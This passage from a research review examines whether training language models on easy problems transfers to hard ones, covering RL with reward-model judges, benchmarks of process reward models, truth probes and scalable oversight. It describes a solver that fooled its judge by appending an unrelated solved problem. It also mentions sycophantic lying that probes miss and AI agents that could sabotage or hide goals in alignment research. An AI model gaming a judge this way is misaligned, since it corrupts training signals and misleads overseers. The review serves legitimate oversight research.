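| Levels 1–5 | Known answers for levels 1–3, judge for all | 45.4% | 14.9% | 39 |

Training only on hard problems made the solver worse at them. It failed nearly nine in ten of them before training, so it must have rarely earned rewards, as in the GRPO experiments on problems that the model almost never solved. A stronger solver might have benefited from the same problems.

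The scores of the solvers trained on easy and hard problems differ by 13 test problems. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Comparing the solvers problem by problem might give a clearer result, but that requires their results on each problem as well as the totals.

The pattern recurs with other methods. In all five comparisons, across three kinds of RL and two sources of training solutions, models solved 2 to 10 more hard test problems when known answers were used for only the easy levels than when they were used for all levels. The comparisons use the same 262 test problems, however, so they are not five independent confirmations.

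Most of the improvement from RL was on easy problems. Training on levels 1 to 3 with known answers helped the solver get 33 more easy test problems right, but only 5 more hard ones. The study's best RL result was an overall accuracy of 34.0%, from a 7-billion-parameter solver trained with MetaMath. The previous best was 33.0%, from a model trained with answers for all levels. Compared with its starting point, the new solver got 23 more easy problems right and only 3 more hard ones.

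The judge's contribution to RL on hard problems was also small. Adding hard questions and the judge's scores to PPO on easy problems raised the number of hard problems solved from 37 to 39 with PRM800K and from 40 to 42 with MetaMath. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse solutions. With DPO, adding hard questions lowered the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28. The cause is unclear. The paper describes a rule that accepts a pair only if the scores differ by more than 1, but the judge's scores are between 0 and 1, so no pair could qualify without a known answer.

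### When a solver exploits the judge

Training a solver to get high scores from a judge can make it produce wrong solutions that the judge overrates, a problem called over-optimization. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a solver undergoing RL attempted the problem it was given, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve correctly. The judge scored the whole response and gave it full marks even though the solution to the original problem was wrong. Preventing this required rules that allowed only one final answer and no text after it.

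Choosing among finished solutions can cause a milder version of the same problem, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution with a very high score. Sun and colleagues suspect this is why best-of-n did worse than weighted voting in their experiments.

### Judges on harder problems

Later studies tested judges directly by asking them to find mistakes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to maths problems for *ProcessBench* and had experts mark the first wrong step in each, if any. A judge must find that step or conclude that there is no mistake. The score combines accuracy on solutions with and without mistakes, so a judge that always answers "no mistake" scores zero. In the table, difficulty generally increases from left to right, from school word problems to olympiad problems.

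| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B (automatic step labels) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K (human step labels) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| o1-mini (a general reasoning model) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The judge trained on human labels, using only MATH problems, carried over much better than the other two specialised judges, but its score still fell 18 points from MATH to Omni-MATH. Part of the decline may be unrelated to difficulty, because solutions to olympiad problems have more steps and so more places where the first mistake could be. Skywork's cutoff between right and wrong steps was also chosen to work best on GSM8K, which may have made its decline look steeper.

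Automatic labels become less reliable as problems get harder. A step is labeled good if it tends to lead to the right answer, but a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found mistakes in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

Claims of good transfer also depend on the baseline. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports "strong generalization from easier to harder problems" because a small judge trained only on MATH beat Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter judge on both olympiad sets. But Skywork's judge scored only about 19 on each.

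A judge may fail on harder problems because the questions or the ways of solving them are unfamiliar, according to Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*. They gave a judge similar questions and solution steps to refer to, which raised its score from 50.9 to 57.3 on Omni-MATH and from 65.6 to 74.6 on the easier GSM8K. The method helped on both but didn't close the gap between easy and hard problems.

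Reasoning before scoring may help judges more on hard problems. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained judges to write out their checks of each step. The advantage of these judges over one that scores directly was largest on levels 3 to 5 of MATH and on harder physics questions. They needed only about 8,000 step labels, compared with 712,000 for the direct scorer. The tests were small, with 100 maths problems and 86 physics problems.

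### Judges and stronger solvers

Harder problems usually require stronger solvers, whose mistakes may be harder to find. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the effects of problem difficulty and solver strength by having 15 general language models judge one another's solutions. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

As problems became harder, judges rejected more correct solutions, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. One reason for the added rejections is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which makes checking no easier than solving. On the hard problems, 39% of the wrong rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

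Judges caught far fewer wrong answers when the solver was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong ones can reason consistently from an early error. Llemma was a weak solver, so its mistakes may have been unusually easy for Sun and colleagues' judges to find.

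More capable judges were not always more accurate. On hard maths problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. These judges had no special training on easy problems, so the results show how difficulty affects judging but not how well such training transfers.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 200 solutions by strong models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) to recent olympiad-level problems, most of them requiring proofs. Experts spent more than 500 hours checking the solutions. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model that had scored 78.3 at finding the first mistake on ProcessBench scored 37.3 here. Weak judges marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 scored 69.7, so the task was possible for a strong enough model. The marking was also stricter than on ProcessBench, because each step had to be properly justified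 as well as true, which may explain some of the drop.

Less reliable scores can still be useful for training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on levels 3 to 5 of MATH, with rewards from a judge that never saw the correct answers. Accuracy on the 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, while training with known answers reached 76.9%. Random rewards raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

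When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the solver usually failed, accuracy reached 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with known answers, a difference that could be chance. The judge had become overconfident, giving solutions an average 28% probability of being correct when only 17% were. Both researchers work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge. The judge has 26 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as the solver, so the experiment does not show whether a judge can supervise a model more capable than itself.

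## Why do the studies reach opposite answers?

The studies disagree mainly because they use different training methods, define "hard" differently and compare against different baselines. Any of these can change the result from favoring easy data to favoring hard data. Coarse difficulty groups and human ratings of difficulty probably explain less of the disagreement, since they tend to shrink the gap between easy and hard data without reversing it.

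| Study | Who defines difficulty | Levels | Training method | Training data | Accuracy before training | Tested on | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly people | 2 or 3 | Prompting, linear probes, fine-tuning | 8 to 320 examples | 4.8% (GSM8K) to 85.9% (ARC) | Hard questions | Training on hard data |
| Sun and colleagues (2024) | People | 2 | Fine-tuning, judges, RL | MATH levels 1–3 | About 20% before RL | MATH, all levels and hard ones | Training on hard or all levels |
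| Yang and colleagues | People | 2 | Fine-tuning, prompting | 2,500 problems, or 1 to 4 in a prompt | — | Pairs of easy and harder questions | Other mixtures of easy and hard |
| Ding and colleagues | People or other models | 7 | Fine-tuning | About 425 to 10,000 problems | — | Full range of difficulty | Random sample of equal size |
| Pikus and colleagues | The model being trained | 3, plus a random set | GRPO | 747 GSM8K problems or 12 puzzles | At most 66% (Qwen3-4B, GSM8K) | Whole test set | Untrained model |
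| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of other models | 10 | Fine-tuning | 76 to 1,203 questions | High in easy bins, low in hard ones | The other nine bins | Untrained model |

A dash means the comparison doesn't use a starting score. Any two rows differ in several columns, so the published results alone can't show which difference explains the opposite answers. Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence.

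### Coarse groups of problems

Kordi and colleagues suspect that studies with only two or three difficulty levels overestimated transfer. Two experiments by Pikus and colleagues give a rough test of this because they split the same tasks differently. One compared the hardest tenth of problems with the easiest tenth. The other divided the problems at a pass rate of 25% and compared equal numbers from each side. The table shows test accuracy after training on hard data minus test accuracy after training on easy data, in percentage points.

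| Model and task | Hardest tenth vs easiest tenth | Below 25% vs above |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 30.7 | 16 |
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 22.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B, Shuffled Objects | 12.8 | 6 |
| Phi-4, Shuffled Objects | 3.2 | 0 |

The coarser split reduced the lead by more than a third in every case, but training on easy problems never came out ahead. The two experiments also used different numbers of problems, so the coarser split may not account for the whole change.

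Grouping problems by difficulty can still hide a loss if the groups are too coarse. Suppose training on easy examples raises scores by 4 points on moderately hard problems and lowers them by 2 points on the hardest. A study that combines equal numbers of both in one "hard" group will report a gain of 1 point.

The number of difficulty levels hardly matters on ARC. When Hase and colleagues trained on easy, medium or hard questions, accuracy on hard ARC questions differed by at most 0.2 points. Kordi and colleagues used ten difficulty bins, which made almost no difference on ARC either.

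### Human or model ratings of difficulty

To test whether human ratings explain the disagreement, a researcher can change how questions are ranked by difficulty and keep the questions, model and training method the same. Hase and colleagues did this and found that easy data still recovered most of the gain when they ranked questions by four smaller models' predictions instead of a human measure. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found the best transfer between similar difficulty levels even when the ratings came from human results.

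Human ratings alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the disagreement. But the test is limited, because a difficulty ranking based on four small models is cruder than one based on thousands, and these four were too weak at GSM8K to provide a ranking of its problems.

A human measure of difficulty could reverse a result if it ranked problems in roughly the opposite order from a model-based one. Answer length has a weak negative correlation with the IRT scores of Kordi and colleagues on four datasets: −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, −0.17 on GPQA-Extended, −0.14 on IFEval (a test of following instructions) and −0.13 on MuSR. But none of the six studies bases its main result on answer length.

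### The choice of task

Five of the six studies use GSM8K and still disagree, so the task can't be the whole explanation. But changing the task can turn a gain into a loss within a single study. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5 models in the same way on each dataset, training on one GSM8K difficulty bin helped on the others, while training on the hardest BBH questions lowered accuracy on the easy ones. The GSM8K bins were also much smaller than the BBH bins, so the task was not the only difference.

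The losses on BBH may also reflect a change in the kind of question. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* provides some evidence that such changes matter. It uses scheduling problems that list the steps of a task, how long each takes and which must come first. The model must find the shortest possible total time.

To mow a lawn, for example, you fetch the mower (5 minutes), check the fuel (5) and the parts (15), start the engine (5) and mow (60). The two checks can happen at the same time, so the shortest total time is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes.

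In one study, researchers wrote the same problems in ordinary language, as graphs and as computer code. After 40 training steps on the ordinary-language version, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 53.8% of the ordinary-language test problems. After another 40 steps on the graph version, it solved only 43.1% of them, although the underlying problems in training were no harder. Some apparent failures to transfer between difficulty levels could therefore come from a change in the form of the questions.

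### The same easy problems with different training methods

Even with similar data, the method affects how much a model gains. Hase and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama-2-70b on their MMLU questions from 48.3% to 56.8% by putting ten random examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on 160 examples raised it to only 52.8%, about half the gain. With either method, easy data still recovered most of the benefit of hard data.

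The scheduling study shows a larger effect. The researchers measured each problem's complexity by adding up the points and links in its graph. They trained Qwen models on 802 problems with a complexity of 14 or lower, then tested them on problems of all sizes. They used four methods:

- **Plain fine-tuning:** The model learned to give the final answer without any reasoning.
- **Distillation:** The model learned from correct solutions, with reasoning, that a larger model had written.
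- **Self-taught reasoning:** The model learned from its own correct solutions over ten rounds. If it couldn't solve a problem, the researchers gave it the answer as a hint.
- **GRPO:** The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and earned a reward for each one that was correct and in the required format.

Every method except plain fine-tuning improved accuracy on the more complex problems, and GRPO did best. But with every method, accuracy still fell as complexity rose.

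Differences other than reinforcement learning may explain this result. Plain fine-tuning was the only method without written reasoning, and it may have taught the model to answer immediately, which would hurt most on problems with many steps. GRPO also used much more computation, with 20 rounds of training compared with two passes through the data for the fine-tuning methods.

The experiment therefore shows that whether easy data helps can depend on the method. It doesn't show whether easy data works as well as hard data, because no model trained only on the complex problems.

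### When hard examples harm fine-tuning

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, tested whether reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning because it ignores the hardest examples. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models on image tasks and sorted the training examples by difficulty, based on a model's eight attempts at each one. An example was easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise.

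They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of each kind. One task was to name the object in a photograph. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on similar photographs and on two unfamiliar kinds of image: artistic pictures of the same sort of object, and natural photographs that tend to fool image classifiers.

| Training examples | Similar photographs | Artistic pictures | Misleading photographs |
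|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

Training on hard examples helped about as much as training on medium ones when the model was tested on similar photographs, but it cut accuracy on artistic pictures by 14 points. The effect was much smaller in a second task, drawing a box around the object a phrase described. After training on hard examples, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 1 point on one unfamiliar test and gained 0.4 on the other.

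Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the full image-naming set. Training on data with even 5% hard examples lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on artistic pictures and 2.5 points on misleading photographs, compared with training on no hard examples.

Lu and colleagues found that hard examples produced larger gradients throughout training, so each one changed the model more. This is because fine-tuning makes a larger correction when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. If the answer is a single word to which the model gives probability p, fine-tuning raises the model's internal score for that word in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.95 when p is 5%.

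GRPO learns little from examples the model almost never solves, because its updates on them are close to zero. Supervised fine-tuning makes its largest updates on those same examples.

If this is why reinforcement learning generalizes better, fine-tuning should generalize just as well once the hard examples are removed, and it did. The table shows the average accuracy on four unfamiliar tests, two for each task.

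| Training | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all examples | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO, all examples | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuning, medium only | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| Fine-tuning, easy and medium | 59.4% | 61.1% |

The paper gives 62.1% for the last figure, but the four scores behind it average 61.1%.

The number of weights that training changes also matters. In these experiments, the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, and the larger model scored 49.6% on artistic pictures after ordinary fine-tuning. When they adjusted all the weights, it scored 28.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 46.7% after GRPO. Kordi and colleagues adjusted all the weights, whereas Hase and colleagues adjusted a small added set or none. This may help explain why only Kordi and colleagues found widespread losses compared with zero-shot.

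The study doesn't directly measure easy-to-hard generalization, because unfamiliar images are not the same as harder problems. Some of the hard examples may also have been unclear or mislabelled. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the official one-word label, so a reasonable synonym would have counted as wrong.

### When a teacher scores every step

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solutions and a teacher model scores every token. The feedback on each token is

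log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gave it 20%, the feedback is log 3, or about +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 5%, the feedback is about −1.4, and training makes it less likely. The method doesn't check whether the final answer is right.

With this method, the difficulty of the training problems made little difference. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* compared training on school word problems from GSM8K with training on the hardest part of the DeepMath collection, using about 8,000 problems from each. The students' average scores on six maths tests, most of them at competition level, differed by less than two points. Either set produced over 80% of the gain from a varied collection, which generally did best.

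The researchers also sorted problems by how often the teacher solved them. Students learned as much from 25,000 problems that the teacher failed in all four attempts as from 25,000 that it always solved.

Sorting by the student's own success made almost no difference either. The table shows average scores for two students.

| Problems in training | 1.5-billion student | 7-billion student |
|---|---|---|
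| All | 41.4% | 52.4% |
| Only those the student never solved | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Only those it always solved | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| All except those it always solved | 42.0% | 52.8% |

The student seems to copy the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers to particular problems. Prompts from outside mathematics also improved maths scores, even those that only tested whether the model followed instructions. This worked best when the teacher and student came from the same model. If the subject of the prompts matters so little, it is not surprising that their difficulty also matters little.

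### How much feedback each problem provides

These experiments suggest that difficulty matters less when the model gets detailed ("dense") feedback on each problem than when it gets a single ("sparse") reward for a long solution.

| Training method | Feedback | When the model always fails | Effect of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One reward per solution | Nothing to learn from | Often large |
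| Fine-tuning on short answers | The correct answer | Strongest push | Large on artistic pictures |
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning | Every token of the teacher's solution | Still a full solution to copy | Fairly small |
| On-policy distillation | A score for every token of the student's solution | Still a score for every token | Under two points |

The third row is based partly on another experiment by Lu and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on 6,400 school questions with a teacher's reasoning, and using only the medium questions raised the average score on six tests by about 1.5 points. Du and colleagues similarly found only small differences when they fine-tuned a model on long solutions to easy, medium or hard competition problems.

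Dense feedback may not be the only reason, because in the last two rows a more capable model supplies the guidance, so the student can learn good reasoning from any problem. It is also unclear how far the pattern holds for fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning, because in *ScaleDiff* training on difficult problems beat training on simple ones by 3.3 points, a larger difference than in the other two experiments.

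### How hard the problems are for the model

In reinforcement learning, how difficult the problems are for the model being trained can change whether easy or hard data works better. Problems labeled hard worked best when the model sometimes solved them and worst when it failed every attempt. Those results come from different models and data, but Yadav and colleagues isolated the effect better by training models of different sizes on the same MATH problems. Leaving out the two hardest levels helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no difference overall to the 3-billion-parameter one, so the advantage of easy data disappeared in the larger model but didn't reverse.

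Model size seems to matter less in supervised training. Kordi et al. and Hase et al. each saw similar patterns at every model size they tried. One likely reason is that a model can learn from an answer it is shown even if it would never have produced that answer.

### What each result is compared with

The same models can rank differently on different tests. In Lu and colleagues' image-naming experiment, the model trained on hard examples beat the one trained on easy examples by 6 points on similar photographs but lost to it by 16 points on artistic pictures.

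The same result can also look large or small depending on the baseline. The table applies the comparisons from three studies to the GSM8K results of Pikus and colleagues.

| Model | Hardest tenth vs untrained model | Hardest tenth vs random tenth | Gain from easiest tenth as a share of gain from hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +34.2 points | +4.7 points | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | +39.4 points | +4.6 points | 21% |
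| Phi-4 | +37.3 points | +1.1 points | 40% |

Training on hard problems looks extremely valuable when the baseline is the untrained model, but it adds between 1 and 5 points over a random sample of the same size, the baseline Ding and colleagues used. Easy data looks poor when judged by a ratio like the supervision gap recovered, as in the last column.

The choice of baseline can change whether training appears to help. A model trained on easy examples may beat its own zero-shot score but do worse than a model trained on a random sample, so a study using the first baseline would report a gain and a study using the second would report a loss. The baseline can't change which of two training sets does better on the same test, because both are compared with the same score.

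Some of the conflict also comes from how researchers summarize one another's work. Kordi and colleagues cite Pikus and colleagues as finding that training on the hardest examples consistently beats using all the data. In the experiment that included all the data, training on problems with a pass rate below 25% did better than training on the full set in five of six cases, twice by a single point. In the sixth, Qwen3-8B on Shuffled Objects, training on those problems gave 81% and training on the full set gave 84%.

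## What does the evidence mean for supervising models on problems people cannot check?

Training on easy problems can reduce the number of hard problems that experts have to label. Researchers don't yet know whether it would work for problems that no expert can judge, because they have tested it almost entirely on hard problems with known answers. Experiments that more closely imitate the case where nobody can check the answers have had mixed results. In that case, a failure could also go unnoticed.

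### The hopeful argument

The case for easy data as a solution to scalable oversight has three premises:

1. People can label easy problems accurately.
2. Training on those problems improves a model's answers to hard ones nearly as much as training on hard problems would.
3. This remains true when the hard problems are beyond what people can judge.

Developers who use no labels for hard problems, rather than just fewer, must assume that training on easy examples still transfers to problems people cannot judge. Hase and colleagues concluded that scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought".

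Having only a few labels for hard problems is much less risky than having none. A developer who trains on easy problems to save money can still pay experts to answer 100 hard ones as a test. That would measure the model's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to notice a serious failure. If nobody can answer the hard problems, the developer can't run this test.

### Hard problems with known answers

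Researchers test models on problems with known answers because they could not score the models otherwise. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore not extend to problems for which almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels, such as unsolved scientific questions.

Someone has already solved every exam question, and the facts and methods it requires are probably in the model's pretraining data. If training on easy examples works by eliciting what the model already knows, it may do little for an unsolved question, whose answer appears in no text.

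A difficulty gap of many school years may also be a poor guide to what happens on problems that experts cannot judge. Hase and colleagues' largest gap is from third-grade to college questions, which are still easy for the specialists who write and mark them. They defend this gap by noting that Burns and colleagues had called for tests of gaps as large as third to twelfth grade.

Hase and colleagues list several reasons a problem can be hard for people. It may require special training or a lot of time, people may be unsure of their answers, experts may disagree, or the only reliable method, such as running an experiment, may be expensive. Grade level and the number of reasoning steps mostly reflect training and time. They are less informative about questions on which experts disagree, where supervision may be weakest.

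### Can a probe recognise the truth in harder problems?

If a model represents truth in the same way for simple and advanced statements, as Hase and colleagues suggested, a linear probe trained on easy questions should also recognise correct answers to hard ones. This would be especially useful when a model's own answers are unreliable, because a probe doesn't depend on them.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this on models they had fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". On addition problems with Bob's name, for example, the model learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice's name and tested them on the hardest quarter with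 Bob's.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best kind of probe, trained on easy questions, averaged 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between them. In a test that did not restrict training to easy questions, the figure was 89%. The jump in difficulty seems to have lowered performance moderately.

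Results varied widely between tasks. The same kind of probe had a supervision gap recovered (SGR) of 92% when judging whether a review was positive, 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. On questions about capital cities, SGR was below −100%, but the two baselines there were only 0.04 apart, and dividing by such a small gap makes the ratio very unstable.

Adding unlabeled harder questions to the training data made some probes worse. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels by looking for a direction in which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on easy questions and 15% when trained on questions of every difficulty.

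Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector only on activations from Alice's easy questions. It could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. A detector like this might warn people not to trust an answer even if it cannot supply the right one.

The experiment imitates a supervisor who knows less than the model, but the fine-tuning for Alice used correct labels, apparently for hard questions as well as easy ones. This may have made the truth easier to find, and nobody could provide such labels for questions with unknown answers.

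Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found sharper limits on easy-to-hard transfer. They made statements about where cities are harder by adding steps, without requiring different facts. An easy statement might be that exactly two of two listed cities are in France, and a harder one that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on two-city statements scored 0.57 on five-city statements, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city statements. The first probe's improvement over chance (0.07) was only 22% of the second's (0.32).

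The probes transferred better to a new subject than to problems with more steps. A probe trained on single arithmetic operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities but did much worse on arithmetic with two operations. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on problems with three.

In the arithmetic tests, the model may not have known the answers, because it had to process each statement without writing out any steps. Even a probe trained directly on three operations scored only 0.59 with one of the prompts. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the five-city result, since a score of 0.82 was possible there. But a model can judge a two-city statement by comparing two facts, so the five-city statements may have required a new skill, counting, as well as more steps. The five-city statements were also longer. The largest model in the study had only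 9 billion parameters.

Other studies disagree about how well truth probes generalize. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that they generally fail on new tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is more positive, but its test of negated statements counts any score above 0.5 as successful generalization, so a probe could pass and still be nearly useless.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B that transferred well between five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. This failure is worrying for oversight because training on human approval could encourage that kind of lie. In models without chatbot training, probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the other types.

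### Tests that resemble real supervision

Canavan and colleagues built datasets to test three problems that could arise in real supervision: a feature that stands out more than truth, a training set with few examples of one kind, and questions with no right answer. They compared the probe trained on number comparisons with several methods that use no labels. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, judged each statement without writing out their reasoning.

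Political leaning had already misled the probe on fact-checking questions. To test how much a distraction's prominence matters, the researchers gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem and asked which was better. When the prompt also mentioned a professor whose answer agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

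A similar problem arose with online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the probe's answers matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the explicitness labels. People who could not label the comments themselves would have no reason to suspect that the probe's scores measured the wrong thing.

With the larger model, the probe scored 0.87 on malicious computer commands, while none of the other methods scored above 0.75 when malicious examples were scarce. The researchers trained those methods on sets in which 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe, because a company looking for malicious commands will have plenty of safe examples and few or no malicious ones. This imbalance could not affect the probe, which had trained only on numbers.

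That success is harder to interpret because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore gain or lose points by responding to the source of the commands instead of what they did.

To test questions with no right answer, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as views on the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. They calculated what share of the variation in scores came from variation among the maths scores. This share is 50% if the method treats both kinds of statement alike and close to 100% if it gives confident scores only to the maths. Every method that didn't use correct labels for the task, including the easy-to-hard probe, scored below 60%. A supervisor could not have used the scores to tell which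 questions the model could answer.

Canavan and colleagues also tried training a probe on labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones, and combining the scores of many probes. These methods sometimes did better, but none was reliable on all three problems.

The results do not rule out better versions of easy-to-hard training. The researchers did not test fine-tuning. Adding other simple true-or-false datasets to the number comparisons made little difference in a preliminary test on GSM8K, but easy examples of the task itself might have helped more. The researchers are most concerned about failures that go unnoticed. If developers used such a method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways people would miss, they might not discover that the method had failed until after serious harm.

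### When there is no clear right answer

Some of the work that people most want to supervise has no known correct answers to check against. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Under the plan, the agents help estimate how likely the next, more capable model is to be secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

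They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. The research includes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people judge with systematic errors. One such task is deciding how much a model's behaviour in an artificial honesty test reveals about its behaviour in real use. If developers train agents on people's ratings of such work, the agents will learn to produce research that looks right, and the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss.

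Developers could instead train the agents on an easier task and rely on transfer. For example, they could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it can then design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. This might work, since both tasks depend on understanding how models behave. But if the existing tests are poor measures of honesty, the agent will have learned only to predict the results of poor tests. Developers also chose the easier task because they couldn't judge the new experiments, so they can't measure whether the transfer worked.

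Later work exposes mistakes in most fields, but a mistake in this research could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the error.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to justify relying on transfer. Researchers could understand generalization well enough to predict when it will work, or they could find a better way to evaluate the hard task, perhaps by breaking it into parts that people can judge. Developers could also use such an evaluation to train the agent directly, although training on the easier task and using the evaluation only as a check might take fewer resources. A judge trained on easy problems would not be enough on its own, because someone would have to check that the judge also generalizes to hard ones.

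This argument shows that good results on easier tasks cannot establish that transfer will succeed, though it still might. More experiments of the same kind may not help much. Bowkis and colleagues warn against treating studies that share an assumption as independent evidence, and easy-to-hard experiments all assume that transfer does not depend on whether the answers are known. If transfer works only where people already know the answers, no test with an answer key will reveal the failure.

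To come closer to the situation where people can't check the answers, researchers could have non-experts supervise models on tasks that only experts can judge. They could also use research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, so that the answers exist but the model can't have memorized them.

Pfau, one of the same four researchers, expresses similar doubts in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the AISI team's plans, calling existing methods "inadequate for scalable oversight". According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the main difficulty in overseeing systems smarter than people is the lack of any way to obtain correct answers. Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He expects conceptual research to be harder to evaluate than experiments, but thinks that AI agents able to run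 experiments could help solve that problem, partly by studying how generalization works.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Another hope is that reinforcement learning on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve models on tasks that a program can't check. Bowkis and colleagues, who cite a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for this idea, reply that models' skill at writing is weak evidence for it. Although writing has no answer key, people can judge it fairly well, so developers can train models on it directly.

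Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured this kind of transfer by training Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts. They varied the prompts and the source of the reward but kept the training method the same. Some models received rewards when their answers to maths problems matched the known ones. Others received scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. The table's two right-hand columns show how often another language model rated the trained models' answers to open-ended requests above those of a reference model.

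| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, known answers | 79.8% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

On MATH500, chat training produced 93% of the gain that maths training did, and on the harder AIME problems it produced 61%. Maths training with known answers transferred less well to one of the chat tests, producing 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Scoring the maths solutions with the reward model raised the chat results only slightly, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the kind of reward.

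Yin and colleagues call a task open-ended if it has no reference answer, regardless of its difficulty. Many chat requests are open-ended but easy, and people can readily say which of two replies they prefer. AIME problems are hard to solve, but a program can check the final answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about transfer from easy problems to hard ones, though it does show that training on checkable tasks can improve performance on open-ended ones. The improvement is smaller than from training on open-ended tasks directly.

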